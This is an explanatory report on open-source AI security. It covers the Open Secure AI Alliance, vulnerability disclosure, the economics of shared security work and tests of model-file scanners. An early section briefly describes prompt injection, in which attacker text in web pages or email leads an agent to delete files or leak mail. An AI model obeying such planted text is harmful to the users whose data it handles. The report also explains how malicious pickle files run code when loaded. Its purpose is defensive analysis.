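# Open-source communities and AI security: shared tools, vulnerability disclosure and reference architectures

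## What open-source communities provide for AI security

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may inspect, use, change and redistribute under the terms of its licence. AI companies rely on it, including those that keep their own models private, and so does most of the software industry. *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (Linux Foundation, 2026) cites estimates that between 76 and 99 percent of commercial codebases contain open-source components. The people who write this software also do much of the work of securing it. They publish tools that test and protect AI systems, run the procedures by which outsiders report flaws, and write designs that other developers copy.

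Companies' own security teams do similar work, though often not in public. People in the field disagree about whether the community's work makes users less vulnerable to attack. In July 2026, a coalition led by the chip maker NVIDIA made a strong claim about this that is worth testing.

### The software around a model

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. It needs other programs to load it, feed it text and act on its output, and an attacker can target any of those programs.

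Developers produce a model's weights with a training library, which supplies the mathematical operations and spreads them over many processors. PyTorch is a leading library for both open and closed models. Developers then save the weights in a model file. Some older file formats could carry program code that ran as soon as someone opened the file, so a downloaded model could take over the computer that loaded it. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face (a company that hosts models for public download), stores the weights and their labels but no program code. NVIDIA says in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that the format guarantees against remote code execution, which means that an attacker cannot use the file to run commands on the machine.

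To answer users' requests, an operator loads the model file into a serving engine such as vLLM, which queues the requests, divides the processor's memory among them and sends back the model's text. An agent framework such as LangChain gives the model a task, then repeatedly carries out the action the model proposes and feeds back the result. Such a system is called an agent. The framework reaches files, databases and mail through a tool connector. The AI company Anthropic wrote the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for these connectors. Under the protocol, a program describes its tools in a fixed form, and any agent that follows the protocol can call them.

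Many of the flaws in these programs are ordinary software flaws. Someone who breaks into a serving engine may be able to read users' requests without fooling the model. Agents add a newer weakness, prompt injection, in which text that an attacker has placed in the model's input, such as a web page or an email, makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. An agent with a tool connector can then delete files or leak mail.

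An agent's harness, the software that lets it observe its surroundings and act, can matter as much as the model. *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Needs One Open Home* (Shimel, 2026) reports a test in which the security company CrowdStrike used comparable models in different harnesses to find vulnerabilities. Nearly 80% of the alarms were false in a generic harness, compared with about 20% in one that CrowdStrike had designed for security work. CrowdStrike sells security products, so the figures need an outside check, but they show why people who secure AI spend so much effort on harnesses.

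### Tools, disclosure procedures and reference architectures

Tools are the most visible thing that communities provide. Some attack a system to find its weak points. A scanner, for example, sends a model hostile inputs and records which ones work. Other tools, such as Safetensors, remove the cause of a security risk. Others make a system's behaviour easier to follow. NVIDIA's NOOA, a research framework for agent harnesses, helps developers test and trace what an agent does.

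A disclosure procedure sets out what happens after someone finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to break a system's security. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can repair it and publishes it after an embargo, which ends once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. The flaw normally receives a CVE when it is published. This is a public identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme that lets everyone who uses the software tell which flaw a warning concerns. Small projects often have nobody with time to manage this work. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026, is an attempt to do it for them, with a shared response team and a standard process for critical open-source software.

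A reference architecture is a published design that shows which parts a secure system needs and how they connect. The Open Secure AI Alliance, in *AI security has to be built in the open*, divides an agent into seven layers, from the model down to the hardware. Other guidance sets out only principles. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, holds that agents should have strictly limited permissions for a specific purpose and should leave records that others can verify, as Journal of Cyber Policy reports in *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary*. Designers sometimes also publish working code, called a reference implementation, which many developers will paste into their own products.

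### Who does the work

Open source relies partly on volunteers. In IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*, Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, calls the model "a little bit fraught" because unpaid people contribute the code and somebody has to check it. He adds that attackers have contributed malicious code too. Maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes to a project and publish its releases, do the checking. AI has added to their work. In October 2026, the Linux Foundation announced survey results in which a quarter of incoming pull requests, or proposed changes to code, counted as "AI slop".

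Company employees write much of the rest. HPE's engineers contribute to SPIFFE and SPIRE, which let programs prove their identity to one another, and NVIDIA is a major contributor to PyTorch. Companies also give money. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI granted $12.5 million for open-source security, partly to help overworked maintainers sort the growing number of AI-generated vulnerability reports, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

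Foundations coordinate this work. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit organisation that hosts projects for companies that otherwise compete. Its Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a governing board, a technical advisory council and working groups, including one on AI and machine-learning security and another on vulnerability disclosure. OpenSSF also publishes guidance, and in November 2026 it announced a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI (OpenSSF, 2026). OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a separate non-profit whose volunteers write free security guidance, including a widely used list of the main risks in applications that contain language models.

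### Open code and open governance

A licence sets out what people may do with code, but not how the project is governed. Governance includes deciding what goes into the next release, which bug reports get attention first and who owns the project's name. A single company can make all of these decisions even when the code is fully open.

Companies write much of the "community" tooling. NVIDIA's researchers wrote NOOA. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, has published the source code of the gateway its customers use to reach AI features, as it explains in *Building AI security in the open* (2026). Anyone can read this code and learn from it, but one employer pays the people who write it and could reassign them next year. Users who dislike the result can fork the software, which means copying the code and developing it separately. They then need their own maintainers, and most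 people who install the software or build on it will probably keep using the original.

Some companies transfer their projects to foundations. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol went to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, and Safetensors went to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. Such a transfer gives outsiders a say over the project but does not in itself bring new maintainers.

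Open code lets people outside a project find security flaws and write fixes. The project's governance determines whether anyone accepts those fixes, how quickly, and what happens to users if the sponsor loses interest.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with a lot of open code but hardly any governance. Three days earlier, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had published an open letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the training code and data are public. Patience, Montenegro and Ashley (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*, interpret the letter and the launch as a coordinated push while the US government was considering restrictions on such models.

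NVIDIA argues that defenders need tools as strong as the advanced AI attackers already have, and that renting a closed model leaves them dependent on a provider whose safety filters may block urgent requests. Commercial models refused that month when Hugging Face tried to use them to analyse an intrusion into its own systems. Open tools, in NVIDIA's view, stay under the defender's control and let many people look for weaknesses. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, told IT Brew that independent researchers can review one another's solutions and spot blind spots. NVIDIA therefore concludes that governments should treat open models and security tools as defensive assets and should not impose blanket restrictions on them.

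The Hugging Face case gives some support to the claim about control. A separate claim, about scrutiny, is that software ends up safer for its users when many outsiders can examine and repair it. The value of community maintenance depends on this claim, but NVIDIA's launch post contains no measurements that would establish it.

The alliance began with 37 members, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. By 4 August it had more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). SAFE is a proposed system for sharing reports of AI incidents. NVIDIA's extended list has 122 names, including vLLM, LangChain, Amazon and Mistral. Amazon and Mistral were not among the first 37. GitLab announced that it was joining in October. Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, told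 Tech.eu that hundreds more companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them.

Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not on the list. Meta did sign the open letter, and Google and OpenAI signed it belatedly, but Anthropic did not, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company stayed out because he feared that people would turn open-weight models into weapons and wanted mandatory safety tests for all AI models, as The Stack reports in *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. The others' motives are less clear. Patience and colleagues suggest that a closed-model company might disagree with the thesis, not want to lend credibility to a group that promotes a rival's platform, or not have been invited.

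Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do share security work. All three take part in Akrites and were founding sponsors of the Coalition for Secure AI. The coalition started with a governing board and a technical steering committee, according to *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS* from AI News.

Shimel welcomed the new alliance's launch but pointed out that NVIDIA had announced no public charter, independent board, steering committee or funding model for it. The Linux Foundation was a member, but membership did not give it control. Shimel argued that the alliance would remain NVIDIA's initiative as long as NVIDIA convened, funded and directed it, even if its code was open, and he called for a single neutral home.

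The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, and the foundation promised "neutral governance", according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) expected companies to be more willing to contribute because NVIDIA would no longer control the group. That is plausible. However, the alliance's home page under its new owner has a mission, a request for comments and an enrolment link but names no board or steering committee, so outsiders cannot yet tell from it who settles disagreements between members.

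Doubts about the alliance's purpose continued after the move. NVIDIA sells chips, and every additional model needs them. Weatherford said the alliance began because lawmakers were discussing new rules for open and closed models and NVIDIA wanted to "get ahead of the conversation". When Tech.eu asked whether the alliance was a symbolic gesture, he replied that its success would depend on its participants and pointed to how many there were. The number of members is weak evidence that it is more than symbolic, since joining requires little of a company and may please its customers. But the sceptics have commercial interests too. Axios, in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money by selling access to models that only they hold. These interests are a reason to ask both sides for evidence, but they do not show which side is right.

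### The misuse objection

The most serious objection to the alliance's case is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train out its safeguards and use it to attack others. The developer cannot recall the weights, a point Amodei has emphasized.

NVIDIA accepts that the danger is real but argues that closed systems can also be misused, that secrecy does not stop determined attackers from finding powerful AI, and that the remedy is combining openness with safeguards, evaluation and quick repair. The Linux Foundation concedes more, calling the risks of open weights "real and distinct" because modified copies are hard to trace. It too thinks that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models.

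The reply rebuts the belief that closed models are harmless, but it does not address the point about recall. Patience and colleagues say the two camps view risk differently, with one valuing the defender's ability to inspect a model and the other valuing the developer's ability to revoke it. They add that attackers get the same open models, without refusals, and that many security teams lack the processors and skills to run a large model themselves.

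The objection is weaker for software than for models. Nobody can recall a released version of PyTorch or vLLM either, but the people at risk from a flaw in vLLM are its users, who have good reason to install the repaired version. Someone who has stripped a model of its safeguards has no reason to replace it. The case for open-source security software therefore does not depend on the case for open weights, although the alliance argues for both together.

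### The security gap

Judging whether community work makes users safer requires a measure of exposure, such as the security gap, which is the time during which a flaw leaves users open to attack. The gap has four stages: introduction, discovery, fix and installation.

In a hypothetical case, the maintainers of a serving engine release version 2.1 with a feature that reads a setting from the model's file and passes it, unchecked, to the operating system as a command. Anyone who can get an operator to load a doctored model can run commands on the operator's machine. Ten months later, a researcher notices the flaw and reports it privately. She and the maintainers agree on an embargo of up to 90 days and use 28 of them. A bank and a university have used the engine since the day version 2.1 came out.

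| Stage | Event | Date | Days exposed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Version 2.1 appears with the flaw | 10 March 2025 | 0 |
| Discovery | The researcher finds and reports it | 14 January 2026 | 310 |
| Fix | The maintainers publish version 2.8 and a CVE | 11 February 2026 | 338 |
| Installation | The bank updates | 13 February 2026 | 340 |
| Installation | The university updates | 30 June 2026 | 477 |

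The maintainers did well to repair the flaw in four weeks, but that period was a small part of the total exposure for either the bank or the university. Most of the bank's exposure came before any defender knew of the flaw. The university added 139 days to its own exposure after the repair was free to download.

The danger also varies over the period. Before discovery, the flaw may be unknown to everyone, or an attacker may have found it first, in which case the embargo protects nobody. Once the maintainers publish the fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Laura Guazzelli, a security architect at OpenSSF, says that AI has collapsed the time between a bug's discovery and an automated attack on it. If she is right, the university's 139 days were the most dangerous part of the whole period.

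Each kind of community work affects a different part of this timeline. A good reference architecture may keep the flaw out of the code or limit what an attacker gains from it. Scanners and outside reviewers can find the flaw sooner, and a disclosure procedure can shorten the wait for a fix. Installing the fix is mostly up to users, whom an open-source project usually cannot compel and often cannot identify. A study of one stage therefore does not show what happens at the others. The most common statistic, the number of published vulnerabilities, is ambiguous even as a measure of discovery, because it rises both when developers write worse code and when more people look for flaws.

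## The economics of shared and in-house security work

Someone has to pay for the work at each stage of the security gap, but most of the benefit often goes to people who did not pay. How much this matters depends on the kind of work.

### A published fix as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot exclude people who have not paid. A published fix to open-source software meets both conditions. The thousandth firm to install a fixed serving engine takes nothing from the first 999, and the licence allows all of them to use the fix for free.

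Suppose 40 firms run the same serving library. Auditing and repairing the code would cost $300,000 and save each firm $30,000 in expected losses from break-ins. Together the firms would save $1.2 million, four times the cost, but a firm that paid alone would lose $270,000. If all 40 split the bill, each would pay $7,500 and end up $22,500 ahead. But a firm that let the other 39 pay would keep the whole $30,000. If enough firms try to free ride in this way, nobody commissions the audit.

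A foundation can avoid the problem by collecting pledges that fall due only if all 40 firms sign. A firm that refuses to sign then loses the audit too. But one slow or poor firm can hold up the audit for the rest.

A large user can also solve this problem. If one of the 40 is a cloud provider that stands to save $400,000, it will pay for the audit alone, and the others will benefit without paying. Knowledge Problem (2004), an economics blog, asks: "If the low value agents are free riding, so what?" The free riding is harmless as long as the smaller users would not want to pay for anything beyond what the large one provides. But suppose a second, deeper audit costs another $300,000 and would save the provider $100,000 and each of the other 39 firms $10,000. The joint saving is $490,000, but no firm will buy the audit alone because none would save as much as it costs. A rich sponsor may therefore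 fund the most urgent work but not all the work worth doing.

In-house work avoids the problem when only the firm that pays can use the result. If a bank restricts which files its agent may read, nobody else gains, so the bank has good reason to pay for the work. But if forty firms each audited the shared library and kept the results private, they would spend $12 million in total, much of it on finding the same flaws. A firm that repairs only its own copy must also reapply the repair whenever the library changes, so it has a selfish reason to send the fix upstream, to the project where the code originates.

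### Varian's three cases

The economist Hal Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, showed that the damage from free riding depends on how people's efforts combine. In his model, user *i* puts in effort *xᵢ* at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit and gains *vᵢ* if the system works. The probability *P* that it works rises with the combined effort *F*, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each user chooses the effort that maximises

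*vᵢ · P(F) − cᵢ · xᵢ*

Varian uses the walls of a city to illustrate three ways of calculating *F*:

- **Total effort:** *F* is the sum of everyone's effort, as when a wall's strength depends on all its builders.
- **Weakest link:** *F* is the smallest effort, as when attackers climb over the lowest part of the wall.
- **Best effort**, which Varian calls "best shot": *F* is the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

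When security depends on everyone's total effort, a user keeps working until one more unit of effort costs as much as the benefit it brings them. The user with the highest ratio of benefit to cost is still willing to work when all the others would stop, so that user does all the work. Because this user ignores what the others would gain, total effort is always too low.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the shortfall. Suppose the probability of failure is 1/(1 + *F*), where *F* is the firms' total effort, and each of 40 identical firms values a working system at ten times the cost of a unit of effort. If each firm considers only its own benefit, *F* reaches about 2.2 and the system fails 32% of the time. If the firms acted together, *F* would reach 19 and the system would fail 5% of the time. With 100 firms, the best joint effort would be higher, but firms considering only their own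 benefit would still contribute a total of about 2.2.

Best effort gives the same outcome, with one user doing all the work. In the weakest-link case, effort beyond that of the least careful user is wasted, so everyone reduces their effort to the level of the user with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. If all users are identical, they can reach the best joint outcome without outside help, since anyone who slacks also hurts himself. Problems arise when users differ. A large group is more likely to include both someone who can do the work at low cost and someone for whom the cost is very high. Varian concludes that additional users make a system more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link.

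The stages of the security gap fit these cases roughly as follows.

| Stage | Effort that counts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Mostly weakest link | One careless change can add a flaw, however careful the other contributors are |
| Discovery | Total effort, or best effort where a flaw takes rare skill to see | Hours of searching add up, and one good finder can serve every user |
| Fix | Best effort | One correct repair is enough |
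| Installation | Each user's own effort, or weakest link where users share data or networks | Every user must install the fix |

Installation needs the most care. If the bank and the university in the earlier example have separate systems, the university's delay in updating hurts only the university. But if the university's server holds passwords to the bank's server, an attacker can reach the bank through the university even if the bank updated promptly. Money for discovery and repair should therefore go to whoever is best at the work, while money for installation should make updating cheaper for the slowest users, for example by testing updates so that they do not break anything.

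Varian draws a similar distinction for the law. Under total effort, a fine should fall on whoever can prevent failure most cheaply. Under weakest link, courts should set a standard of care and make those who fall below it pay. He also finds that when people commit one after another, someone who moves early can refuse to contribute and leave the cost to the rest. Reliability is then no higher than when everyone chooses at once, and it may be lower. To avoid this loss, those with the least to gain should commit first, because the biggest beneficiary could hold back if it went first.

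Varian's last model adds an attacker, whose effort cancels the defender's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter an attack. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender must work as hard as it can. Pooling lowers the defenders' ratio, since 40 firms together have 40 times as much to lose as one. A popular library is also worth more to an attacker, because one flaw may expose all 40 firms. If the firms defended it separately, each would face an attacker with far more to gain than that firm has to lose.

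### Anderson's symmetry result

Attackers can also read open code. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that under ideal conditions this makes no difference to security.

He began with a model from software testing. Suppose that random tests hit flaw *i* at a rate *Eᵢ*. The probability that the flaw is still undiscovered after testing time *t* is e^(−*Eᵢt*). An undiscovered flaw adds *Eᵢ* to the rate at which the program fails, so the expected failure rate is the sum of *Eᵢ* · e^(−*Eᵢt*) over all the flaws. Testers find the common flaws early and are left with the rare ones. In a large program, the number of flaws with a rate near ε settles at about *K*/ε, where *K* reflects the initial quality of the code, and the sum becomes

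∫ *K* e^(−ε*t*) dε = *K*/*t*

Doubling the testing time therefore halves the failure rate.

Now suppose that closing the source makes every flaw λ times harder to find. In *t* hours of testing, the defenders find only the flaws they would have found in *t*/λ hours with the source. An attacker who could read the source would then find flaws at a rate of *K*/(*t*/λ), or λ*K*/*t*. But the attacker cannot read it either, so he finds them λ times more slowly, at a rate of *K*/*t*, the same as for the open program.

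For example, if *K* = 1, λ = 5 and the system has had 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw with open source. With closed source, the defenders have done the equivalent of only 2,000 hours of testing, but an attacker works at a fifth of the speed and so still needs 10,000 hours.

Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, noted that some people had taken the equivalence result to mean that open systems are never better. He meant it as a way to identify what matters in a given case. The result holds only if there are many independent flaws, they are discovered at random and repaired immediately, and openness helps attackers and defenders by the same factor. λ cancels, but *K* and *t* do not. If publishing code attracts more testers, *t* rises and the program becomes safer; otherwise, publication doesn't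 help the defenders.

### What breaks the symmetry

A company that keeps its source private still lets its own testers read it. If they did all the testing, the failure rate outsiders face would be *K*/(λ*t*), which is λ times lower than in the symmetric case. Anderson thought this advantage would soon disappear in a commercial product, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the source would outweigh a few dozen insiders, even if λ were 100. His argument is weaker for AI services, because a company that runs a private serving engine on its own machines never gives outsiders the program, so they can only send it requests. Insiders may keep their advantage for years, although the company also has to do without outside help.

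Budgets are unequal too. Anderson compares attackers to bandits who can gather at any one bank on the frontier while the sheriff's men must guard every bank. A component's safety depends on the scrutiny it gets, and volunteers mostly fix the failures that annoy them. Anderson doubts that volunteers would examine an obscure device driver as closely as an enemy government might. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler (2006) offers one answer in *Wealth of Networks*, which points to Linux and the Apache web server as successes of a way of working that does not rely on markets or managers. As Anderson summarises the argument, a large community may include people who will do almost any job for very little. That is plausible for a famous project, but much less so for a small library with two maintainers.

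Rare flaws favour attackers whether the code is open or closed. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one and can expect to find it in 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has a 0.1% chance of finding that same flaw. If all 40 firms searched for a million hours each and shared their results, the chance would rise to only about 4%. In a system like this, defenders gain more by removing a whole class of flaws, as Safetensors did by taking program code out of model files.

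Delays in repair also break the symmetry, because Anderson's proof assumes that flaws are fixed immediately. He cites a finding that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems only the eighth time customers reported them. His own team once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent that time arguing about which department was to blame. Users are also slow to install repairs. In 2005, Anderson wrote that most network attacks exploited flaws for which a repair was already available.

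Automated discovery of flaws could favor either open or closed code. If attackers and defenders run equally good tools on open code, neither side gains an advantage from them. With closed code, only the owner can run the tools on the source. Sharing makes the tools cheaper for defenders, because one scan of a library can serve all its users. But if a tool finds flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, the list of unrepaired flaws grows, and an attacker with the same tool can compile the same list. AI-generated reports already overload some maintainers, which suggests that repair may now be the bottleneck.

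Openness may also affect the initial quality of code. Programmers may take more care when they expect strangers to read their work, and commercial deadlines can make good programmers careless. However, Anderson notes that paid maintainers are easier to coordinate and may do better once the excitement of a new project has worn off.

### Many eyes as a hypothesis

The best-known argument for openness is a claim about *t*. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. The essay's chapter *Release Early, Release Often* states more formally that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly describe almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it.

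This implies that flaws should be found sooner in projects with more reviewers and fixed sooner in projects with more developers. Raymond's evidence was his experience of Linux and of fetchmail, a mail program that he ran in the same way as a deliberate test. Fetchmail was a single success with no comparison project, so it cannot show that the number of people made the difference.

The word "enough" also makes the law hard to refute, because a defender can always blame an old flaw on too few reviewers. A fair test has to count the people who examined the code, not everyone who could have. Security flaws are a harder case than the bugs Raymond had in mind, because ordinary bugs annoy users until someone reports them, while a vulnerability may have no visible effect until someone looks for it. Researchers have tested the law on real projects, with mixed success in separating the effect of reviewers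 from other causes.

### Rescorla's doubt

More reviewers are useful only if finding flaws makes users safer. In his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether it does.

Imagine a researcher who has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she discloses it, attackers learn of it too and break into the systems of users who have not yet installed the fix. Call the cost of those break-ins *C*ₚᵤᵦ. If she stays silent, there is a probability *p* that an attacker finds the flaw independently. He then exploits it in secret, at a cost of *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ, until others notice and the flaw becomes public anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

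*p* · (*C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ + *C*ₚᵤᵦ) > *C*ₚᵤᵦ

If the secret attacks would cost $1 million and the public ones $9 million, *p* has to exceed 90%. If a program contains a huge number of flaws and people find them at random, *p* is tiny, and removing one flaw barely reduces the number left for attackers.

Rescorla looked for signs that the stock of undiscovered vulnerabilities was shrinking. He studied 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database and the discovery rate in four operating systems, two of them open source. None of the four showed a significant downward trend over its whole life. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only the 1999 group showed such a trend. Even on assumptions that favoured disclosure, about half the flaws remained after 2.5 to 3.5 years. He concluded that the evidence did not show enough benefit to justify the effort of finding flaws, but he did not say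 that finding them was definitely a bad idea. The database was in poor condition, and he could not measure how many people had been searching.

Other security specialists objected to the assumption that flaws are discovered at random. Cramer (2004), a security officer at Duke University, pointed out that when a new type of flaw becomes known, researchers and attackers all search for more examples of it. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote in a mailing-list discussion that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004), replying in that discussion, agreed that rediscovery was an open question.

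*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) examined 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004. Two or three people had independently reported 14 of them, or 7.7%, so *p* is not negligible. At that rate, though, disclosure would be justified only if secret attacks did at least 12 times as much damage as public ones. The true rate is probably higher, because Ozment could count only repeat reports that arrived while Microsoft was preparing a fix, usually within three months. *Taking Stock* (2017), a later study of rediscovery, still called on policymakers to assess more rigorously the harm of keeping flaws secret.

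Ozment also traced 39 flaws in the open-source operating system OpenBSD and found signs that the number of remaining flaws was shrinking. His later work with Stuart Schechter, which used more data, showed a slower decline that began later. Both results weaken Rescorla's argument, but they don't settle whether it holds for other software.

Two of Rescorla's qualifications matter for AI software. He limited his argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw and said that automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. Ozment lists the use of similar tools as one reason people find the same flaws. If researchers and attackers now use similar AI models on the same public code, *p* could be far higher than either of them measured. Rescorla also noted that a company with closed source may be able to include a repair in a regular update without announcing the flaw, which an open-source project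 generally cannot do because anyone can read the change. Installing repairs faster lowers *C*ₚᵤᵦ and so strengthens the case for disclosure for both open and closed source.

### Observations that would favour each approach

Having two teams audit the same library independently would help to decide between these arguments. If each finds 20 flaws and 10 are the same, the library probably contains about 40 (20 × 20 ÷ 10). If only one is the same, the estimate is 400. A large overlap would favour pooled audits, because separate ones waste money and each fix removes a noticeable share of the danger. A small overlap would make a second team worth having, but it would also support Rescorla's doubt, and money might be better spent on limiting what an attacker can do with any flaw. Teams that use the same tools will find more of the same flaws, so the experiment needs teams with different methods.

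The case for shared security work would be stronger if outside reviewers regularly found serious flaws that a project's sponsor had missed, and if most users installed the fixes within days. The case for in-house work would be stronger if popular projects had few active reviewers, if most break-ins came through settings and code that only the victim used, or if companies repaired private code sooner and attackers learned little from the updates.

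Some findings would favour doing both shared and in-house security work. Anderson notes that software can seem reliable after long testing by one person and then show several bugs as soon as someone else tests it. If company teams often find flaws in shared libraries that the maintainers missed, and report them upstream, their in-house work also helps protect other users. Similarly, if firms with their own security staff install a shared fix within days and firms without them take months, the fix is worth much more to a firm that also pays for in-house work.

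## How shared tools work and how they perform in tests

How useful a tool is for finding flaws or blocking attacks depends on how often it misses them and how often it raises false alarms. Researchers have measured these errors for several tools, sometimes on only a few hundred files. Developers tend to need the tools in the order they handle a model. They download a file, check where it came from, test how the model behaves and put filters around it.

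### Why opening a model file can run code

Python programmers often save data with pickle, a module that comes with the language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and the program that opens the file carries them out in order. Most instructions only place a number or some text in memory, but others call a function. An ordinary PyTorch model needs such calls, because a function has to reassemble each tensor (a block of weights) from the stored numbers. An attacker can write a file that calls a different function, such as one that passes a command to the operating system. The command runs while the file loads, before anyone uses the model.

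EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, says in its post *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that security specialists knew about this danger but many people who worked with models did not.

Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face developed safetensors to eliminate the instructions. A safetensors file contains the length of its header, then the header, then the raw numbers. The header uses JSON, a common text format for labelled data, to give each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. For example, it might place a 1,024 by 1,024 tensor of four-byte numbers between byte 0 and byte 4,194,304 of the data. The loader looks up the position and reads the bytes without calling any function specified in the file.

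Safetensors files also load quickly. A program can load a single tensor without reading the rest of the file, and EleutherAI put the speedup at around 100 times on an ordinary processor. This probably helped the format spread, since people who don't think about security still want fast loading. By April 2026 it was the default format on Hugging Face's hub, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

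### The safetensors audit

Before making the safetensors format their default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI ordered an outside audit and agreed to publish all of it. Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing the code in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, none rated high severity. Three were rated medium, three low and three informational, and one was unrated.

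In one medium-severity finding, the auditors reported that the safetensors library did not check that the data ended where the header specified, so an attacker could append a second file. The auditors built files that one program would read as a safetensors model and another as a PDF, a ZIP archive or a different model. A company could then inspect one model and run another. Hugging Face changed the library to reject any file with extra data at the end.

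The auditors also found that a utility for converting old PyTorch files to safetensors could run an attacker's code, because it has to open the old file first. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, and the auditors counted the matter as resolved, although opening the old file is still as dangerous as before.

Hugging Face received the draft report on 27 March, and by 26 April it had resolved nine of the ten findings. For the tenth, it had banned tensors of size zero but then lifted the ban because PyTorch itself produces them. This quick repair fits the best-effort case in Varian's model, because three organisations with a lot to gain paid for the work and every other user got it for free.

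Two Trail of Bits specialists with a week to look found no way for a safetensors file to run code through the library. That finding is narrower than the claim in EleutherAI's headline. Trail of Bits warned that its reports do not list every flaw, and EleutherAI concedes in its own post that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The audit rated the library's memory safety as strong but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak. Trail of Bits also advised dropping JSON in the next version, because two programs can read the same ambiguous JSON text differently, but Hugging Face still described a JSON header three years later.

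### Scanning older files

Many older models are still in pickle format, so users need a way to tell harmless files from malicious ones. Matthieu Maitre started Picklescan, an open-source scanner for this purpose. Hugging Face had a similar tool and joined his project, describing the collaboration as a partnership with Microsoft.

A scanner of this kind reads the instructions without carrying them out and compares the functions they name with a list of dangerous ones. The list is hard to get right because attackers will find a harmful function missing from a short list, and a long one will include functions that harmless models need. PickleBall, a research tool, uses a stricter method. It works out from a library's source code which functions that library's models use and blocks everything else. Other tools run the file and monitor what it does.

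*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compares tools of all these types on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones. It also introduces one of the tools, ModelShield.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allows only the functions a library needs | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Watches the file as it runs | 47 | 0 |
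| DynaHug | Compares the running file with a learned profile | 84 | 252 |

DynaHug flagged every file, so its perfect score for detecting malicious ones is meaningless. Its developers had trained it on text-generation models, and it treated every other kind as suspicious. ModelShield missed 44% of the malicious files. According to the paper, many of those did nothing malicious when they ran, and one was mislabelled, so a tool that monitors behaviour had nothing to detect. That reasonably explains those misses, but a user would still want to know about a malicious file that did nothing harmful during a test. Another scanner raised 16 false alarms because it bans a basic Python function that harmless models often use.

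Malicious files made up a quarter of this test, but they are surely much rarer on a public hub. Suppose a hub holds a million pickle files, 100 of them malicious, and the tools perform as they did in the test. PickleBall would catch all 100 but also reject about 202,000 harmless files. ModelShield would catch 56. It raised no false alarms in 252 tries, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.2%, which would mean some 12,000 false alarms on the hub. PickleBall would suit a bank that loads ten models a year and can have an engineer look at the two it rejects, but the hub could not have engineers look at 202,000 files.

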